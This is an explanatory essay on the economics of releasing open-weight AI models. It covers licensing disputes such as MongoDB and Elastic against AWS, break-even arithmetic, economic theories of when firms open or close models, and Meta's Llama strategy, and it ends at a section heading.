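# Can a company profit from releasing advanced AI models openly?

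## What an open AI release gives away and what is left to sell

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model on their own computers, modify it and sell access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to these closed models through their own apps or through an API, a paid interface that lets other software send requests to the model. Other developers, including Meta, Alibaba, Nvidia, Mistral and DeepSeek, have published the weights of large models, some of which compete with the closed ones. Mozilla's report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model in September 2026 three points behind the best closed model, at 60 percent of the price.

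Training an advanced model takes a large investment, and a developer that publishes the weights cannot stop a competitor from running the same model for less. That makes it hard to charge for the model itself. So far, open models earn little. Mozilla estimated, when it announced the first edition of its report, that open models handle roughly a third of AI use and take in 4 percent of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) draws on the same report and gives the open share as 20 percent of tokens, the units of text in which developers measure and price model use (each about three quarters of an English word). Taken at face value, these figures mean that a given amount of use brings in between a twelfth and a sixth as much money on an open model as on a closed one.

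The copying that threatens sales also affects safety. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists among the distinctive properties of open models that the developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor how people use them.

### The parts of a release

"Open" covers very different amounts of disclosure, because a developer ends a training project with much more than a file of weights.

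| Part | What an outsider can do with it | Do "open" releases include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, sell access to it, or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples to change what it does) | Yes, by definition |
| Inference code | Run the trained model to answer requests, as its developer does | Usually, at least the code that defines the model's structure |
| Technical report | Learn the design and the test results | Usually, with little about the data |
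| Training code | Repeat the training, or change it | Seldom |
| Training data, or a full account of it | Rebuild the model and check what it learned from | Very rarely |

White and colleagues divide the same material more finely, into 17 components in three classes. The lowest class, Open Model, includes the model's architecture, its final weights, a technical report, test results and short descriptions of the model and its data. The middle class adds the code for training, running and testing the model. The top class, Open Science, adds the datasets, the code used to clean them and snapshots of the weights from partway through training. They found that most developers publish only the architecture and final weights, and most often hold back the data.

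The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Its definition requires a system to come with the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release the data itself but must describe all of it, including whatever it cannot share, and say where to find the public parts and where to buy the rest. When Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against this standard in August 2026, none included the data recipe. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies on what they disclose, also found training data opaque in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

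Several groups have tried to turn this range into a scale. The analyst firm RedMonk uses four levels, from most to least open: everything, including the data; open code and weights, with the data optional; only the weights and the code to run them, under a true open-source licence; and weights that anyone may inspect, under a licence that restricts their use. The European Open Source AI Index scores each part of a release separately. It distinguishes the base model, which the main training run produces, from the version that users meet after further training, and a developer can publish one while keeping the other private.

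The *Openness Index* from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, scores models out of 18 points and rescales the result to 100. Six points are for availability (access to the weights and how permissive the licence is) and twelve are for disclosure of data and methods. A developer that published weights under the most permissive licence and disclosed nothing else would score 33. The highest-scoring models come from organisations that don't depend on selling them. The models at the top, with 89, come from the Allen Institute for AI, which is a non-profit, a Swiss public consortium and a research institute in Abu Dhabi. A model from Nvidia, which makes its money on chips, follows at 83.

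A developer that withholds its training data and code may protect its next model, but it does not protect sales of the one it has released. Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, explains that the holder of open weights can adapt a model but cannot rebuild it. That limits a scientist, or a rival that wants to train its own successor, but hardly limits someone who wants to sell the existing model. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a European open-source network, recorded the objection that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires too much, since people had made thousands of variants of Meta's Llama models without seeing the training code.

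The licence can protect those sales in principle, but licensing practice is inconsistent. *Open Source AI Discovery*, a preliminary study presented in October 2025, found that 58 percent of the models in its sample had an unknown licence, while 28 percent used Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licences that allow almost any use, including resale. White and colleagues point out that such licences cover software, whereas model weights are data. They think this mismatch could let a developer demand royalties after its model had spread widely, though they call this an untested legal gray area.

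### How software companies earned money from free code

Selling something that customers can have for nothing is an old problem in software, and companies found four main answers.

A company can build a large and profitable business on free code, as Red Hat did by selling support. Its main product is a version of the free operating system Linux, and its customers paid subscriptions for tested releases, security fixes and help when their servers failed. Red Hat (2019) reported revenue of $3.4 billion for the year to February 2019, 88 percent of it from subscriptions, and net income of $434 million. That July, IBM (2019) completed its purchase of the company for $34 billion, ten times its annual revenue and 78 times its profit. Red Hat had the advantage of writing only part of the software it supported, because many other companies paid programmers to write the rest.

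A second answer, known as open core, is to give away a basic product and charge for extra features. Elastic, the company behind the search software Elasticsearch, gave away the core and charged for security, monitoring and analysis tools. The third, dual licensing, relies on the fact that some free licences require anyone who distributes a product containing the code to publish that product's source code too. A company that wants to keep its source private buys a commercial licence instead. The database MySQL is the standard example. Dual licensing works only if the seller owns the rights to all of the code.

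The fourth answer is hosting, where the customer could install the software but would rather pay the developer to run it. In *Approval*, a message to the Open Source Initiative's licence reviewers, Eliot Horowitz (2019) wrote that MongoDB, the database company he co-founded, sold a hosted service, Atlas, along with subscription packages. Of the four answers, hosting is the closest to an AI developer selling access to a model it has also published, and it is also the one that other companies can copy most directly.

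### MongoDB, Elasticsearch and the cloud companies

MongoDB published its database under the AGPL, a licence that requires anyone who runs a modified version as a public service to publish the modifications. A cloud company could comply by publishing any changes it made to the database, while keeping private the much larger body of software that made its service convenient. Computing's *AWS guns for MongoDB with DocumentDB service offering full compatibility* reported that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were already repackaging MongoDB as cloud services by 2018.

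In October 2018 MongoDB replaced the AGPL with its own licence, the Server Side Public License, or SSPL (MongoDB, 2018). The company had spent about $300 million on research and development over a decade, and Horowitz, then its technology chief, complained that it was too easy for cloud vendors "to capture all of the value while contributing little back to the community." According to MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ*, anyone who offers the database as a service must publish the source code of the entire service, including the management, user interface, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting software, so that a user could run a copy of it. No large cloud company was likely to accept this, so in practice the SSPL worked as a ban on hosting. The Open Source Initiative has not approved it as an open-source licence.

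The ban had two gaps. Versions MongoDB had released before the change stayed under the old terms, and a licence on code does not cover a product that imitates the software without using its code. In January 2019 Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched a database that, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon DocumentDB (with MongoDB compatibility)* (2019), customers could use with their existing MongoDB programs and tools. Database Trends and Applications' *Amazon's War with MongoDB Heats Up* noted that the service contained no MongoDB source code and copied the interface of version 3.6, which predated the SSPL. Amazon must have begun work on it well before the licence changed, so the SSPL did not provoke the imitation, nor did it stop Amazon from launching the service.

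Elastic went through a longer version of the same dispute. Its core code was under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which let AWS sell an "Amazon Elasticsearch Service" without asking. Elastic's post *Amazon* dates the company's complaints to 2015. Elastic first tried to keep an advantage by publishing new features, from 2018, under a licence that barred cloud companies from selling them. In January 2021 it also moved the core code to a choice between the SSPL and its own licence. *Doubling down on open, Part II*, the post announcing the change, accused cloud providers of selling open-source products without contributing back, which "diverts funds that would have been reinvested into the product".

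AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* rejected the charge. AWS listed nine changes to Elasticsearch that it had offered to Elastic, counted more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the search library underneath, and quoted Elastic's 2018 promise never to change the licence of its Apache code. The journalist Christine Hall (2021), in *Is Elastic Stretching the Truth in Its Spat With AWS*, also doubted Elastic's account and called the licence switch a typical move for a company built on open-source software. AWS had better evidence on whether Amazon contributed code, but the two companies were fighting over customers' money, and code contributions do not pay Elastic's engineers.

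AWS took the last free version, 7.10, and developed it separately as OpenSearch, a project that Simon Willison's *Elasticsearch is open source again* dates to April 2021. After a trademark settlement in 2022, Elastic announced that its own service was the only one on AWS that used the name Elasticsearch. In 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as a licence option, which made its software open source again, and its founder wrote of the 2021 change that "while it was painful, it worked." He has an interest in saying so, and he offered no revenue figures. The gain he described was that Amazon had committed itself to a different product under a different name, but Elastic had also acquired a permanent, well-funded competitor built from its own code.

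Both of MongoDB's gaps exist for AI models. A developer cannot take back weights it has released under a free licence. A host, meaning a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it, has even less work to do than AWS did, because the weights are a finished file with no code to maintain after the split. However, a model is close to worthless after three years, when a database would still be perfectly good, so the developer can set new terms on a product people want each time it releases a better model.

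### What is different about AI models

The software companies could survive on modest margins because they spent their money gradually. MongoDB's $300 million was spread over ten years, and it had customers during that time. An AI developer pays for computing, data and research staff before it can sell any use of the model, and the model may turn out to be mediocre. According to the European Open Source AI Index, only "a select few large companies" have access to the computing power needed for training.

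Selling access to an AI model also has a running cost, because every answer takes up time on expensive chips. By contrast, a database developer pays nothing more for a copy once someone has downloaded it, and a Red Hat subscriber runs Linux on the subscriber's own machines. An AI developer therefore keeps less of each extra dollar of API revenue than it would from a software licence, where nearly all of it is profit. The relevant figure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

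AI models also become outdated quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) observed at the end of April that all three of the leading open-weight models had come out within the previous week. By July one of the three developers, Moonshot AI of China, had already released a successor. Open models also compete with more capable closed ones. Mozilla puts the open–closed lag, the time the best open model takes to match what the best closed one could already do, at about four months, and notes that the gap reopens with every new generation. Prices fall quickly too. By Mozilla's figures, the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, or about three times cheaper each year. Falling serving costs offset part of the developer's lost revenue, but a business plan based on today's price will be wrong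 within months.

The last difference is that outsiders can't contribute to a model as directly as they can to open-source software. When AWS fixed a fault in Elasticsearch, it could send the fix to Elastic, whose engineers could read it, accept it and ship it to everyone. Weights can't be corrected that way. They are a very large set of numbers produced by one training process, and an outsider who improves a model by fine-tuning it creates a separate model. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* found that about 2.5 percent of all models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, build on Alibaba's Qwen family. These variants spread Qwen's name and show Alibaba what people want from it, and outsiders also write much of the software that makes open models run well. But Alibaba alone still pays to train the next Qwen, whereas Red Hat shared the cost of developing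 Linux with others.

### The break-even rule

These differences can go into a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose a developer spends a fixed sum on a model, sells access by the token, and pays a certain amount to serve each token. It recovers its money when

tokens needed = fixed cost / (price − serving cost).

A hypothetical developer spends $500 million training a model, charges $3 per million tokens and pays $2 to serve them. It earns $1 per million tokens, so it must sell 500 trillion tokens to recover the $500 million. If it publishes the weights, rival hosts with no training bill to recover offer the same model at $2.20, and the developer has to match them. It then earns 20 cents per million tokens and must sell 2,500 trillion to break even.

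| Price per million tokens | Serving cost | Gross margin | Tokens needed | Revenue at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $2.00 | 33% | 500 trillion | $1.5 billion |
| $2.20 | $2.00 | 9% | 2,500 trillion | $5.5 billion |
| $2.20 | $1.20 | 45% | 500 trillion | $1.1 billion |

The 27 percent price cut multiplies the sales volume needed to break even by five, because the margin on each sale has to cover the fixed cost and the cut removes four fifths of that margin. At $2 there is no margin left, so no volume is enough, and below $2 every sale adds to the loss.

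Lower prices attract more use, and advocates of open release count on this. But to make up for the price cut in the example, the developer would have to serve five times as many tokens, and some of the new use will go to the hosts. If the developer serves a quarter of all the tokens run through its model, total use has to reach 10,000 trillion tokens before the developer breaks even.

The developer has to sell these tokens before a better model displaces its own. If that takes a year, it must sell 1.4 trillion tokens a day to reach 500 trillion, or 6.8 trillion a day to reach 2,500 trillion. If it takes six months, both rates double. Once the model is displaced, the developer needs a new one and has to pay the fixed cost again.

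The rule is crude because it treats price and serving cost as constant, although both fall, and leaves out reputation, which may help sell the next model. It still shows what a developer can change.

### Ways to keep a margin

The developer can serve the model more cheaply than its rivals because it knows the model best and can design it around the chips it owns. In the last row of the table, a serving cost of $1.20 cancels the whole effect of the price war. However, rivals can copy this advantage if the technical report and inference code explain how it works, and a big cloud company may already have cheaper electricity and better terms from chip suppliers.

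A seller can charge more than the cheapest host by offering better service, as Red Hat did. There seems to be demand for it. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 percent used open models but only 51 percent had put one into production, compared with 63 percent for closed models. They complained about computing costs (27 percent), security and compliance (26 percent), maintenance (24 percent) and the difficulty of deployment (23 percent); only 17 percent said the models were not good enough. Developers with these problems will pay somebody to solve them, but they can choose a company other than the one that trained the model. A cloud provider that already holds their data is a natural choice.

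A restrictive licence can forbid hosts to sell the model or charge them for it, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3. In the illustration, if hosts serve three quarters of all use and pay the developer 10 cents per million tokens, the total use needed to break even falls from 10,000 trillion tokens to 4,000 trillion. The fee also raises the hosts' costs, which raises the floor on the market price. But the model is no longer open source by the usual definition, and some users will prefer a rival with fewer conditions. In Mozilla's survey, 31 percent of buyers gave priority to licensing terms. The developer also has to find out who is hosting its model and make them pay.

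A developer can give itself a head start without changing the licence. It can sell access first and publish the weights weeks or months later, or publish a smaller model and keep the largest one closed. Delay is common enough that Mozilla's September 2026 ranking had a separate label for models whose developers had promised weights but not yet released them. If the developer in the illustration sells 300 trillion tokens at $3 before other hosts offer the model, it has $200 million left to recover and needs to sell another 1,000 trillion tokens at $2.20. The total of 1,300 trillion is about half of what it would need without the delay. However, the early months are also when a closed competitor is most likely to have something better.

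Finally, a company can recover the model's fixed cost through profit on its other products. A complement is a product that people buy more of when another product gets cheaper. Cloud computing and AI chips are complements of a free model because people need them to run it. If the release brings a company $400 million in extra profit on its other products, only $100 million of the fixed cost remains, which the company can cover by selling 500 trillion tokens at the lower price. If the extra profit is $500 million, the company doesn't need to sell access to the model at all. Economists have built formal models of when a firm gains from such a release. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether a particular firm did, because the firm reports the extra profit as part of its chip or cloud sales and doesn't show how much of it came from the free model.

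## What economic models predict about when firms release their models

The break-even rule shows what a release costs a developer, but a profit-seeking firm may still choose one if it gets enough in return. Economists who study open-source software have mostly looked for that return in complementary products and services. Habibi (2025) suggests in *Open Sourcing GPTs* that a developer may also benefit because a released AI model may improve faster than a closed one, and the developer can use the better version in its own products.

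### Faster improvement or licence revenue

In Habibi's theory, a single technology firm owns an AI model at least as good as the best free one. Many software applications could use such a model, though some suit it far better than others. The firm owns the best-suited applications, and other companies own the rest. In each period, the firm can either keep its model closed and charge the other companies for API access, or release the model, which it cannot undo.

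The choice affects how quickly the model improves. The theory assumes that whenever a company spends computing power on fitting a model to an application, the model itself gets better in the next period. For a closed model,

next quality = present quality + gains from the firm's own computing,

and for a released one,

next quality = present quality + gains from the firm's own computing + gains from everyone else's.

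A better model raises the profit on the firm's own applications, but after a release the firm earns nothing from API access. Staying closed also hurts the firm, because companies that find the API too expensive use and improve the free rival instead. Habibi proves that the firm therefore charges less for its API than the price that would earn the most in the short term, unless it is about to release the model anyway.

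The size of the firm's lead over free models determines whether it releases its own. Companies will pay little for a model that barely beats a free one, so a firm with a small lead gives up little revenue by releasing its model, while outside help is worth the same to it however good the free rival is. Habibi shows that if releasing a model and keeping it closed are equally valuable at some level of quality, the firm releases any model below that level and keeps any model above it closed.

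Invented figures can illustrate the switch. Suppose outside improvements would add $100 million to the profit on a firm's own products. Suppose the firm can also earn $20 million from API access for each point by which its model beats the best free one on a 100-point test.

| Lead over the best free model | Extra profit on own products if released | API profit given up | Net result of release |
|---|---|---|---|
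| None | $100 million | $0 | +$100 million |
| 5 points | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| 10 points | $100 million | $200 million | −$100 million |

If the firm releases a model openly while it is level with its rivals and then builds a successor that is ten points ahead, it should keep the successor closed, even if nothing else about its business has changed.

A firm's willingness to release also depends on its size, by which Habibi means its share of all the applications that could use the model. Willingness first rises with size and then falls. A start-up with hardly any applications gains almost nothing from a better model except higher API revenue, so it stays closed. As its share grows, each improvement by outsiders raises profit on more of its products, and it will release even when it has a larger lead. But a firm that owns most of the applications already does most of the improving.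 The few applications outside the firm are the ones that suit the technology worst, so their owners contribute little. We can't tell from the theory where the peak lies, because Habibi chose the parameters to show the direction of the effects and warns against taking them literally.

Patent data suggest that even the largest companies are far from owning most uses of language generation. Habibi looked at the technical categories that appear alongside language generation in US patent applications. Microsoft's patent applications covered 12 percent of these categories, Google's 13 percent, Meta's 11 percent and IBM's 25 percent.

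### Evidence that a lead goes with closure

Habibi tested the central prediction on 86 AI models, using their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge marked out of 100. A model with a 10-point larger lead over the best open model of its time was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. After accounting for this lead, the score itself made no difference, which fits the theory because customers compare a model with the free alternative.

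For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to release a model than other developers. Large technology companies were 21 points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers, which made them about as likely as universities and non-profits. The 21-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 9 points and a plausible range of roughly 3 to 39, and the large-company category contains only Google, Meta and Microsoft.

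These are correlations, and causation could run in the other direction. A company that plans to sell access has good reason to spend more on training, so it may have a lead because it had already decided to stay closed. The sample also predates the large Chinese releases of 2025 and 2026.

Habibi also tested the assumption that outsiders respond to a release. Meta made the first Llama model available to researchers in February 2023. Habibi compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with that of about 4,800 programmers working on projects outside AI. The researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 percent relative to the programmers', depending on the method. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after Llama, and when Habibi counted only activity before that date, the increase was 34 to 62 percent. Contributions to public projects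 rose too, but the increase was clear only among academics, and for researchers in industry it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

More activity on GitHub does not necessarily improve Llama. Habibi's theory adds outsiders' work directly to the firm's model, but fine-tuned variants are separate models. Habibi notes that two Llama variants, MathCoder and WizardCoder, roughly matched GPT-4 on a test of mathematics and a test of programming. Meta would have to pay for more training to build their methods into Llama itself, and the theory leaves out this cost. If outside work is worth less than Habibi assumes, firms should close their models at a smaller lead, and some should never release them openly.

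### Keeping a customer who can leave

Habibi left out competition between developers and called it a critical subject for later research. Xu, Wang and colleagues focus on it in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, last revised November 2026). They ask how open a developer should be when a rival is about to enter the market and the developer's customer could switch to that rival.

The theory has three companies and two periods. The incumbent developer sells access to an AI model. The deployer builds a product on it, such as an office assistant, and has to spend money adapting the model to the product. The entrant is a second developer, whose model becomes available in the second period.

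In the first period, the incumbent sets a high or low fee and decides how open to make its model. The deployer then decides how much to spend on adapting the model, and a better product attracts more use. In the second period, both developers charge the low fee, and the deployer chooses between them. Openness here means anything that makes a model cheaper to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and licence terms, so a well-documented closed model counts as partly open.

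Openness helps the incumbent at first, because cheaper adaptation leads to more use and more fees. It also helps the entrant later, because the deployer can reuse published tools and designs when it adapts the entrant's model. Against this, the deployer has learned the habits and faults of the incumbent's model by working with it, and in the basic version of the theory that experience is useless with any other. The deployer stays if

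strength of learning × first-period use ≥ incumbent's openness.

The strength of learning is how much a given amount of use lowers the cost of continuing with the same model. Xu and colleagues find that the incumbent has three strategies worth considering. The table shows the results of their formulas for their main numerical example, in which the deployer earns 5 for each unit of use and openness can be at most 1.5. They analyze learning strengths only up to 0.267, above which a fully open incumbent might not lose the customer.

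| Strategy | Strength of learning | First-period fee | Openness | The deployer in period two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.192 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Leaves |
| Defend | 0.192 to 0.237 | 2.5 | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Stays |
| Dominate | 0.237 to 0.267 | 0.5 | 1.14, rising towards 1.5 | Stays |

When learning is weak, the incumbent earns more by letting the customer go. At a learning strength of 0.1, it would have to cut its openness to 0.14 to keep both the customer and the high fee, and would earn 6.8 over the two periods. It earns 7.8 with the Harvest strategy, which is to open fully, charge the high fee while it can, and then let the customer go.

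Openness falls and then rises as customers' experience becomes more specific to one model. When the strength of this learning reaches 0.192, the customer becomes worth keeping, and the incumbent switches to Defend and cuts openness from 1.5 to 0.32. As learning strengthens further, experience does more to keep the customer, so the incumbent can publish a little more. Above 0.237, the incumbent earns more by cutting its fee from 2.5 to 0.5. The customer then uses the model far more and gains far more experience, so the incumbent can be nearly three times as open as before without losing the customer.

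In the same theory, a developer that owns the application chooses full openness, even if part of the application can move to the entrant's model, because the developer keeps the application's profit either way. This is a second reason, besides outside improvements, to expect companies with many products of their own to release more.

### How compulsory openness can backfire

Xu and colleagues then suppose that a government requires full openness. The rule makes no difference to a developer that is already harvesting. But if the developer was defending, the rule raises welfare, because adaptation becomes cheaper and the fee does not change. Welfare here means the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users.

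Full openness can reduce total welfare when the developer was dominating, which Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. At a learning strength of 0.26, a developer left alone charges 0.5 and sets openness at 1.41. Full openness is only slightly higher, at 1.5, but it makes the customer leave in the second period, so the developer no longer has a reason to keep its fee low and raises it to 2.5. The deployer then spends less on adaptation, and product quality in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Quality in the second period rises only from 13.6 to 14.1, and total welfare falls by about 3 percent.

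The trap arises only under narrow conditions. In the same example, compulsory openness lowers welfare only when learning strength is between 0.257 and 0.267, and raises it from 0.192 to 0.257. The trap disappears if even a little of the deployer's experience carries over to the entrant's model; a strength of 0.005 for this transferable learning is enough. Running costs can also remove it. In a variant of the example with learning strength at 0.26, adding a cost equal to 5 percent of the deployer's revenue per unit turned the loss into a gain. Every AI product has running costs, and most engineers who have learned to test and correct one language model can apply some of that skill to the next. The result suggests that developers may respond to a disclosure rule by raising prices, but it is weak evidence that such a rule would do harm.

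The theory assumes that the two developers' models are equally capable, so it cannot show what happens when one developer takes the lead. It also assumes that the deployer must buy access from the developer, so it leaves out companies that run published weights themselves or buy access from another host.

### When a regulator decides what counts as open

Governments more often reward openness than require it. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, though not if the developer charges for the model, so developers have a reason to care exactly which models qualify. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a regulator sets a minimum degree of openness, between 0 and 1, and penalizes any developer that falls short.

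A developer and a specialist company first bargain over how to divide the revenue from an AI model. The developer then chooses how open the model will be, and the specialist adapts it to some particular use. Revenue equals the performance of the adapted model. The developer's payoff is

(reputation gain × openness + agreed share × (1 − openness)) × final performance − release cost − hosting cost − penalty, if due.

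The developer thus gains reputation instead of sales when it opens the model. Opening the model also raises the cost of release, which is higher for a better model, and shifts the cost of hosting to the specialist. The specialist benefits because an open model is cheaper to improve. If the model is almost completely closed, the specialist can hardly improve it.

When a model is weak, penalizing the developer for falling below a minimum level of openness can leave both companies better off. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, the model starts with a performance of 0.1. Without regulation, the developer keeps it almost entirely closed, the specialist barely improves it, and each company earns about 0.048. If the regulator sets the minimum openness at 0.6 and the penalty at 0.05, the developer opens the model to exactly 0.6 and the specialist raises the model's performance to 0.27. The developer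 then earns 0.058 and the specialist 0.109.

The two companies need a penalty to reach a deal that suits them both, because they agree on how to split revenue before the developer decides whether to open its model. To make opening worthwhile, the specialist has to offer the developer 97 percent of whatever revenue the developer can still charge for. Without a penalty, the developer could accept that share and then keep the model closed, which would earn it 0.092 under the payoff formula. The specialist would expect this and refuse the deal. The penalty lowers the developer's payoff for staying closed to 0.042, so the specialist can rely on the developer to open the model.

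When the model is strong, a stricter definition of openness doesn't benefit both the developer and the specialist, because the developer loses more sales by opening the model. At best, the stricter definition shifts money from the developer to the specialist, who then does more to improve the model. If the penalty is too small, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, and nobody benefits. If the penalty and the minimum level of openness are both very high, the developer withdraws the model from sale.

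Qiu and colleagues also give a general formula for the smallest penalty that makes a developer comply:

penalty = minimum openness × (sales revenue lost + release cost − reputation gained − hosting cost saved).

The formula for the required penalty does not fit the paper's own example. It gives a penalty of about 0.2, but the developer in the example complies at 0.05, and directly comparing the developer's payoffs with and without compliance shows that anything above about 0.035 would be enough. The formula treats the specialist's improvements as the same whether or not the developer opens the model, although the rule is meant to encourage those improvements. The direct comparison still supports the main conclusion, since the required penalty rises with the quality of the model.

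Qiu and colleagues argue that better models are more closed. They compare the ratings of 15 models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, with the share of each model's components that its developer withheld. Pythia, an early research model, was rated 893, and its developer withheld nothing. Gemini was rated 1,380, and Google withheld 92 percent of its components. The pattern is less consistent among the stronger models. Llama 3 had a slightly smaller share withheld than GPT-4 and a slightly higher rating, while Claude 2 had a larger share withheld than either and a much lower rating. Several of the most open models are also among the oldest, so age explains part of the pattern. Habibi's estimates are better evidence because they compare each model with the best open one available at the time.

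### Predictions to test against companies' records

The theories make several predictions that a company's behaviour could contradict.

| Prediction | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer stops releasing its best models once it is well ahead of the free ones | Habibi; Qiu and colleagues | A developer with a clear lead over other open models goes on publishing its best |
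| Companies with many products of their own release more than companies that sell only model access | Habibi | Start-ups with no other business keep releasing their best models |
| As free models improve, only larger firms find it worth building new ones | Habibi | Small developers keep building competitive models at a profit |
| Where customers can switch easily, a developer opens fully and charges a high fee | Xu and colleagues | A developer opens fully and charges very little |
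| Penalties change what developers of weaker models release, while leaders pay and stay closed | Qiu and colleagues | A leading developer opens its best model to qualify for an exemption |

The first prediction is the best supported and the easiest to check, for instance against Meta's decision to keep its 2026 model Muse Spark closed after years of releasing Llama openly. Such checks need care because a firm may also close a model for reasons unrelated to its lead. The fourth prediction is harder to check because nobody has measured the strength of learning. Xu and colleagues suggest giving teams different amounts of practice with one model and then timing them on new tasks, both with that model and with a rival's.

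Habibi's theory also predicts what companies will lobby for. A firm with a small lead gains if outside developers get better at improving open models, since it expects to release its own. Once its lead is large, it sells access instead, and those developers strengthen the free model it competes with. It would then profit from rules that slow the developers down, whether or not those rules improve safety.

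None of the theories includes the rival hosts that made the break-even calculation difficult. Habibi assumes that a developer earns nothing from access once it has released a model, and Qiu and colleagues assume the same for a fully open one. Xu and colleagues assume that the developer can charge its fee for first-period use no matter how much it has published. Real developers fall somewhere in between. In the illustration above, a firm that could still earn $60 million from hosting after a release would keep releasing until its lead reached eight points instead of five. The theories also leave out national rivalry. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, connects the spread of open models with competition for global technological leadership. That competition could lead a company or its government to accept losses that these theories rule out.

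The three papers also leave out harm from misuse. Habibi mentions the dangers of open models only as a warning from companies. Xu and colleagues count profits and users' benefits as welfare, and say a full assessment of a disclosure rule would also have to consider safety. Qiu and colleagues include the developer's own spending on managing risk in the release cost, and list wider safety risks among what a regulator would still have to consider.

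Leaving out misuse matters much more for the papers' conclusions about welfare than for their predictions about firms. Outsiders suffer most of the harm from misuse, so including it would not change the predicted choice of a developer that cares only about profit, unless the law or its customers held it responsible. But a release that raises profits and users' benefits could still do more harm than good, and the findings that compulsory openness usually raises welfare, or that a penalty benefits everyone, hold only if the extra openness does little damage. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes the spread of dangerous capabilities in a welfare calculation, and considers only whether to release a model that already exists. It treats removable safeguards as valuable only to the extent that they deter casual misuse.

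## Meta, Alibaba and Nvidia: open models that support another business

Under the complement strategy, a company gives away an AI model so that people will buy more of something else it sells, such as cloud computing or chips. A free model can also protect an existing business. In *What comes next with open models* (Interconnects, March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls the best-known precedent, Google's free Android phone system and Chrome browser. The investor Bill Gurley argued in 2011 that Google never meant to profit from either product, and that they kept other companies from getting between Google's search engine and its users.

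Gurley thought the approach worked because an extra copy of such software costs its maker nothing. The same is true of published weights, since whoever downloads them pays for the computers that run them. But models are soon outdated, so the company's other business has to keep paying the fixed cost of developing new ones.

How much the other business gains depends on three quantities:

extra profit = extra spending by the model's users × share of it that the company receives × profit margin on that share.

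The formula includes only spending that would not have happened without the release. The table applies it to the $500 million model from the break-even example, using invented shares and margins.

| Company | Share received | Profit margin | Extra spending needed to recover $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company whose rivals also host the model | 30% | 20% | $8.3 billion |
| Cloud company that hosts most of the use itself | 80% | 20% | $3.1 billion |
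| Chip company with few competitors | 80% | 70% | $0.9 billion |

The chip company needs about a ninth as much extra spending as the first cloud company. The formula fits Meta less well than either of them. Meta makes its money from advertising, and a bank running Meta's model gives advertisers no reason to buy more space on Instagram.

### Meta's case for giving Llama away

In a public letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open release was good for developers, for Meta and for the world. He wrote that Apple had for years set the rules for Meta's phone apps, and he did not want Meta's AI products to depend on a competitor's closed model in the same way. He expected outside developers to make Llama cheaper and better, and pointed out that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because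 suppliers then standardized on them. He also thought the field was so competitive that Meta would not lose a lasting advantage by giving away any one model.

Meta could release Llama openly because it did not sell access to models. Fortune (2025) quotes Zuckerberg's claim that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" the way it would for a closed developer. McGraw Hill's *Why AI's Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* adds that an open ecosystem can weaken competitors that rely on charging for access, and can make a company's methods an industry standard.

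Llama 2, released in July 2023, was free for commercial use, but any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users on the release date had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. The few companies that big, such as Google, compete with Meta. According to Fortune (2023), the licence also barred people from using Llama 2 to improve other large language models. Lambert, who then worked at Hugging Face, told Fortune that Meta seemed to want some control over who used the model and for what. Meta kept the user limit in Llama 3. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms of service, reads this limit as requiring a company above the threshold to stop using the model until Meta authorizes it.

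A limit of this kind gives Meta bargaining power when a very large cloud company wants to sell access to Llama. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2023 that such companies should pay Meta a portion of the revenue, though he did not expect large sums in the near term. *Meta agreed to share revenue with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (Adebayo, 2025) describes a court filing from the copyright lawsuit Kadrey v. Meta, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers said that Meta had revenue-sharing agreements with companies that host Llama. Meta does not report income from these agreements separately, so outsiders cannot compare it with the cost of training.

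Llama made Meta little money. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, says the models gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry, while rivals took in more revenue by selling access to closed models.

### Muse Spark closes the weights

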